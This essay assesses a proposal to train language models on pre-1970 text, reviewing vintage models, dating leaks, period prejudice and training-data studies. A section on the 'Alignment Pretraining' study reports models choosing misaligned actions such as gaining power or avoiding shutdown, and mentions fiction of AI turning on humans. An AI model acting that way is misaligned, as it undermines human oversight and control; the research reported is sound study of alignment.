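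TimeCapsuleLLM, by Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian, was trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Its largest version, with 1.2 billion parameters, can continue a passage but was not trained to answer questions. It scored close to chance in the table above and recalled none of the events on Luo and colleagues' test. Outside English, Kocur built models of Polish up to 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for classical Chinese.

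### Later knowledge in old pages

TimeCapsuleLLM is meant to reflect Victorian London, but it sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Other leaks of later material are harder to notice. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove anachronistic documents. TypewriterLM produced information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. Luo and colleagues traced this to a library record that dated a long-running series by the year it began, which made much later volumes appear old.

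A few leaked facts would do little harm to Roemmele's plan, since he isn't trying to simulate the past. Dating errors are a bigger problem. His formula depends on labels for where and when a text originated, and these are often wrong in library records. Kocur found 13 scans from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, none of which could be identified as modern from the date field. OCR errors can also make old text look modern, as in a Polish encyclopedia where 1289 became 1989.

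The Ranke-4B team drops documents whose dates look doubtful and uses the latest date when several are possible, as Göttlich described in an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). Anyone building Roemmele's corpus would need a similar rule, which would exclude some genuine old material.

### Prejudice and outdated facts

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge twelve contested practices, and the two models gave opposing answers on ten. Talkie called spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony. The researchers chose subjects on which opinion has changed, so ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how often the models would disagree in general. Talkie's answers also can't be treated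 as a poll of 1930. They matched majority opinion in the oldest available surveys on five of the eight items taken from Gallup questions.

The same researchers then had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk with one of the models and try to predict its moral judgements. Before and after, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Participants often asked Talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality, where the attitudes of the period are most jarring, and that may explain some of the drop. The result still counts against the idea that people will find a model trained on old text wiser.

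Kocur warns that his Polish models produce antisemitic statements. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, Talkie's makers also left offensive material in the corpus because removing it would distort the historical record. They moderated the public demonstration instead. That makes sense for a research tool, but an everyday assistant would need a filtered corpus or correction after training.

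Outdated facts are a separate problem, since a model that doesn't produce malicious output can still give dangerous advice. In the late 1920s, an American company sold radium dissolved in water as a tonic. Its best-known customer, the industrialist Eben Byers, died of radiation poisoning in 1932. A corpus that stops in 1930 can include advertisements for the tonic but not reports of his death. Roemmele's cutoff of 1970 would fix this case, but it creates the same problem wherever the correction came later.

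Talkie's predictions have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes Talkie's prediction that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its output also included warnings of lingering hatreds in Europe and possible conflict between China and Japan. Many sensible people in 1930 would have given much the same answer. Its answer about 2026 described a world of steamships and railways.

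### Adding instead of replacing

Roemmele can fairly object that none of these models is the one he proposed. Most stop decades before 1970, and even the latest Ranke-4B cutoff leaves out the last 24 years of the century he proposed. The models are small, they learned from damaged transcriptions, and their makers built them mainly to study history or to see how well a model can go beyond its training text. The tests above measured knowledge, simple reasoning and moral attitudes, but not whether a model defers to authority when the evidence contradicts it, which he cares about most.

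Adding old text to a modern corpus would be a better option than replacing that corpus, which is what he advocates. Underwood and colleagues provide some evidence that old books could add something. They took 60 passages from 16 obscure old books, removed a name from each, and asked four modern models to fill in the gap. The models got none right in 240 attempts. This suggests that such books contain details current models can't supply, though it doesn't prove that the books were missing from their training data, since a model forgets much of what it is trained on only once.

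Repeating text in training starts to help less at about four passes. With four passes, Harvard's books would make up 2.6% of training when added to 36 trillion modern tokens, and a trillion old tokens would make up 10%. That is enough to be worth testing, particularly with patents and technical manuals, where modern coverage may be thin.

Adding old text to modern text would also keep the corrections. The training data would include Painter's chromosome count and its correction, and the radium advertisements along with the report of Byers's death. The vintage projects could not test such a mixture because modern text would have defeated their purpose. Researchers have tried a related approach by fine-tuning modern models on old text.

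## Does the choice of training text make a model wiser or better aligned?

Vintage models can't show which property of old text matters, because their text differs from modern web pages in several ways at once. Roemmele's argument runs together four of them:

- **Age:** when somebody wrote the text.
- **Editorial quality:** how clearly the writer put it and how carefully anybody checked it.
- **First-hand evidence:** whether the writer saw or did what the text describes.
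- **Freedom from later consensus:** whether the text predates, or ignores, what experts went on to agree.

Researchers have shown that the choice of training text can change how a model reasons and behaves, which counts in Roemmele's favour, but very few of them varied the age of the text. Age doesn't determine whether a text is first-hand or contains evidence. A chemist's notebook from 1925 is old and first-hand but probably messy, a horoscope from the same year contains no evidence, and a field biologist's blog from last week is new and first-hand.

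### How much training text comes from Reddit and Wikipedia?

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, recalled on a podcast in June 2026 that Reddit was "about a third" of the training set in OpenAI's last public research paper, according to the trade publication PPC Land. He placed that paper at the GPT-2 or GPT-3 stage. He said of today's models, "We don't know for sure and they don't tell us."

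Huffman's figure of one third matches neither model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 entirely on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia. Pages linked from Reddit made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix. Neither figure counts Reddit's own discussions. Huffman also has a commercial interest in a high number. Reddit sells licences to its data, including one to Google that reportedly brings in about $60 million a year, and it is suing Anthropic for allegedly copying its data without permission.

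Published training mixes vary widely in how much Reddit and Wikipedia text they contain. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the recipe for Falcon, an open model from 2023. Reddit, Stack Overflow, Hacker News, chat logs and YouTube subtitles together made up 5% of that mix, and Wikipedia, scientific papers and US patents together made up 2%. A much smaller research mix, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), was 11.9% Reddit and 6.0% Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a mix of nearly six trillion tokens, of which 0.04% came from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks and 76.1% from general web pages.

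Wikipedia is small by current standards. The Olmo team would have had to repeat every article nearly fifty times to give it 3% of a corpus that size, the share it had in GPT-3's training. Wikipedia's direct share leaves out the many web pages that copy or paraphrase it. Reddit posts have become harder to get because, as *FlexOlmo* (2025) notes, a policy change in 2023 ended unrestricted downloads.

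Roemmele's complaint that training text is recent is better supported. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most documents in C4, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, date from after 2011. C4 also heavily over-represents Wikipedia, which he dislikes, and patents, which he recommends, along with American news.

### Popular tweets

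The best evidence for his suspicion of crowd-pleasing text comes from Twitter. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) selected two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. The "junk" posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts were over 100 tokens long and had no likes, reposts, replies or quotes. The team continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on one set or the other, then gave each the same brief fine-tuning.

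The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is worse in the last three rows.

| Measure | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long documents | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
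| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations. Even the ignored tweets changed these scores a lot, raising psychopathy from 2.2 to 39.7, so popularity doesn't explain the whole rise.

The fall in reasoning is easier to interpret. In 84% of its failures on the science questions, the junk-trained model answered without working through the problem, which is roughly what one would expect from training on short fragments. But popularity mattered more than length on these questions. The gap between models trained on junk and comparison text was 16.6 points when Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, and 10.0 when they selected by length alone. The qualities that earn a tweet hundreds of likes seem to make it worse training material, and Reddit's voting could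 plausibly have a similar effect, though the study didn't test that.

The team also tried a second definition of junk, in which an AI model sorted the posts by quality and classed clickbait and exaggerated claims as junk. Training on this junk alone lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but when a fifth of the posts were good, the score was 77.6. When the junk was short, popular posts, the same share of good text raised the score only to 64.1.

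This experiment varied popularity, length and editorial quality. Every post was from the same three years, and Wikipedia's prose has little in common with that of a viral tweet.

### Text about AI

Roemmele's claim about alignment also has some experimental support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an "aligned" action, which respected the developers' intentions and human oversight, and one that served aims such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

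| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, main questions (%) | Misaligned choices, separate questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The team wrote no training documents for the separate questions, so the improvement in the last row doesn't come just from memorised answers. The added stories of bad behaviour made no difference on those questions.

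An archive that stops in 1970 contains little about AI, so a model trained on it might see a gain like the one in the second row. But most of what it does contain is unsettling fiction. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robots wipe out nearly all of humanity. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000 turns on its crew, and Tice and colleagues name HAL as an example of what they filtered out.

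The biggest gain came from text that Roemmele would presumably throw away. AI models had recently written these documents as invented news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, and they contained no first-hand evidence. They helped because of the behaviour they described, which is not one of the four properties.

### Some bad text can help

Even if junk text does harm, removing all of it from a training corpus can backfire. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found one such case in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion parameters on a constant amount of clean text from C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total.

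Before any correction, making 4chan text 10% of the corpus predictably raised the model's score on one standard toxicity test, from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. The team then applied steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, using a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. Mild steering lowered the score to 36.3 for the model trained without 4chan text and to 16.3 for the model trained with it. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, brought the scores to 38.9 and 27.5, respectively.

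Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few examples of toxic language represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts, while more examples make it distinct, so a correction can target it with less effect on everything else. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, and ordinary fine-tuning on good answers produced hardly any benefit. Strong steering also damaged the mixed model's general predictions more than the clean model's.

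Roemmele told Future Commerce in 2023 that a system needs bad examples. He compared leaving them out to raising children who never see anything bad, and said companies had "rightly" trained on the whole corpus of human knowledge, "the good, the bad, and the ugly". He was arguing against restrictions on what models may say. Li and colleagues' result supports his premise but not that use of it, because the toxic text helped make a restriction work. The experiment varied toxicity, which is a matter of editorial quality, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the text's age.

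### Old bird names

Late in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names when asked for a bird species. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, for example by citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. They called this "weird generalization". Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues report in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the training set used 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*, and that the effect was much weaker in open models.

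This supports the idea that old text carries an outlook, but it also shows that a developer has little control over which parts of that outlook a model picks up. The reference to the telegraph was unintended, and a nineteenth-century persona could just as easily express the period's views on race, as Talkie did in its answer about marriage. Such effects are hard to predict from reading the training text. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict how various datasets would affect a model. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

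GPT-4.1 had learned about the telegraph from its ordinary, mostly modern training corpus, since the bird names can't have taught it that. Fine-tuning on the names brought out the persona.

Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment, but attached the name Michael to 600 requests answered with obsolete bird names. They trained two small open models on these examples, and at most 10% of the answers to Michael sounded nineteenth-century. They then added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other, and stayed low for everyone else.

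Both lists of names came from Audubon's book, so they were equally old. They differed in the fourth property, freedom from later consensus, because later naturalists had kept the names on one list but not those on the other. The result is also another reason to label sources, since a model trained on labelled old and modern text might show a stronger period outlook, and only when the user asks for it.

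### Fine-tuning on period prose

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) varied the age of the training text. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. An automated judge of style then dated this model's writing to the period about as accurately as it dated the writing of a model pretrained on old books. Human readers could still tell that the writing wasn't from the period. The test measured whether the prose sounded right for 1910 and didn't assess whether it was sensible.

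Training on old texts can change a model's style without making it adopt their claims. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model, with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned on astronomy that puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. Its style changed, but openly Earth-centred statements fell from 3.3% to 1.9% of its output.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied a much larger, 70-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it separately for each of 15 historical characters, using 300 answers in the character's voice. The model took on the character's identity 98% of the time. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1,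 the characters' mistaken beliefs rose by only 0.05 after fine-tuning.

The same team tested something close to the independence Roemmele wants. They had the model assert a false belief held by its character, such as Darwin's belief that a substance called the aether carries light, and then told it that many experts disagreed. The model kept asserting the belief 14% of the time, and 62% of the time after a more thorough kind of character training. Since the beliefs were all false, the more thorough training made the model wrong more often. A modern AI wrote the 300 training answers, so this experiment too tested the effect of the training text's outlook rather than its age.

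Shayne Longpre and colleagues tested how the age of pretraining text affects a model in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained models on web text collected in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The models did worse when their training text and the test came from different years, whichever was older, and fine-tuning didn't fully make up for the difference. The study covered only nine years, much less than Roemmele's century, but the pattern fits Talkie's good results on questions about its own period.

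### How much can later training undo?

The training that turns a base model into an assistant uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, while the whole Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens in these later stages, less than 1% as many. Later training can still largely determine how a model behaves by default, because it selects among things the model can already do. It is much less effective at supplying knowledge that pretraining left out.

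Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When then prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the standard model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on extra stories of good behaviour. Pretraining can therefore affect behaviour even after later training, but not always in the expected direction. The model pretrained on extra stories of bad AI also behaved better than the standard model.

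The timing of the good stories mattered surprisingly little. Adding them throughout pretraining led to 13.2% misaligned choices after the later training stages, and adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining led to 15.2%. If old text had a similar benefit, Roemmele could add it to a finished base model at a small fraction of the cost of training a new one from scratch.

The brain rot also persisted after further training. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained Llama on 50,000 examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, and it still fell 17.3 points short on the science questions. The examples came from Alpaca, a dataset of mostly brief answers, which may do little to correct a tendency to skip reasoning. Neither team used the long reinforcement learning on checkable problems that leading companies now rely on, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain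 in a current commercial model.

### Does "uneditable" mean true?

A text's lasting influence on a model is welcome only if the text is right. Roemmele considers old pages more believable because nobody can revise them, but Harvard Magazine points out that old collections include revised editions and passages that editors inserted. An unaltered page can also be wrong, as Painter's chromosome count was. Tjio and Levan corrected that count well before Roemmele's cutoff, but other errors lasted longer.

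In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no spiral bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand people, and he concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. His paper was wrong, even though it was first-hand and based on a large sample. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, using a better stain, found the bacteria in patient after patient, and they turned out to cause most stomach ulcers. A corpus that ends in 1970 has Palmer's paper without the correction.

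Roemmele could point out that the old record also includes a 1940 paper in which Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron reported such bacteria in over a third of the stomachs they examined. The right answer was therefore in the record, but a reader in 1970 would have seen a small study contradicted by a much larger one, and could hardly have known that the small one was right.

Modern models already make mistakes of this kind. SciTechDaily's *AI Is Rewriting History With Outdated Neanderthal Facts* covers a study in which two researchers had chatbots describe and draw Neanderthal life and found that the results relied on outdated scholarship. Training on more old text without dates attached could make the problem worse.

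Original records do sometimes correct a later story. In March 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people in Queens had watched a man attack Kitty Genovese three times, and that nobody had called the police during the attack. Psychology textbooks repeated the story for decades as proof that bystanders don't help. In 2007 Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins checked it against the trial records and other archives. They found no evidence that 38 people had watched, or that the witnesses had done nothing. There were two attacks, and the second was inside a building, where most of the neighbours couldn't have seen it.

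This is the kind of correction Roemmele hopes for, in which a court transcript shows that the textbooks are wrong. But the mistake also began in an old source, a newspaper report from 1964, the same year as the trial. Nobody can revise the report or the transcript, and his formula would score both highly.
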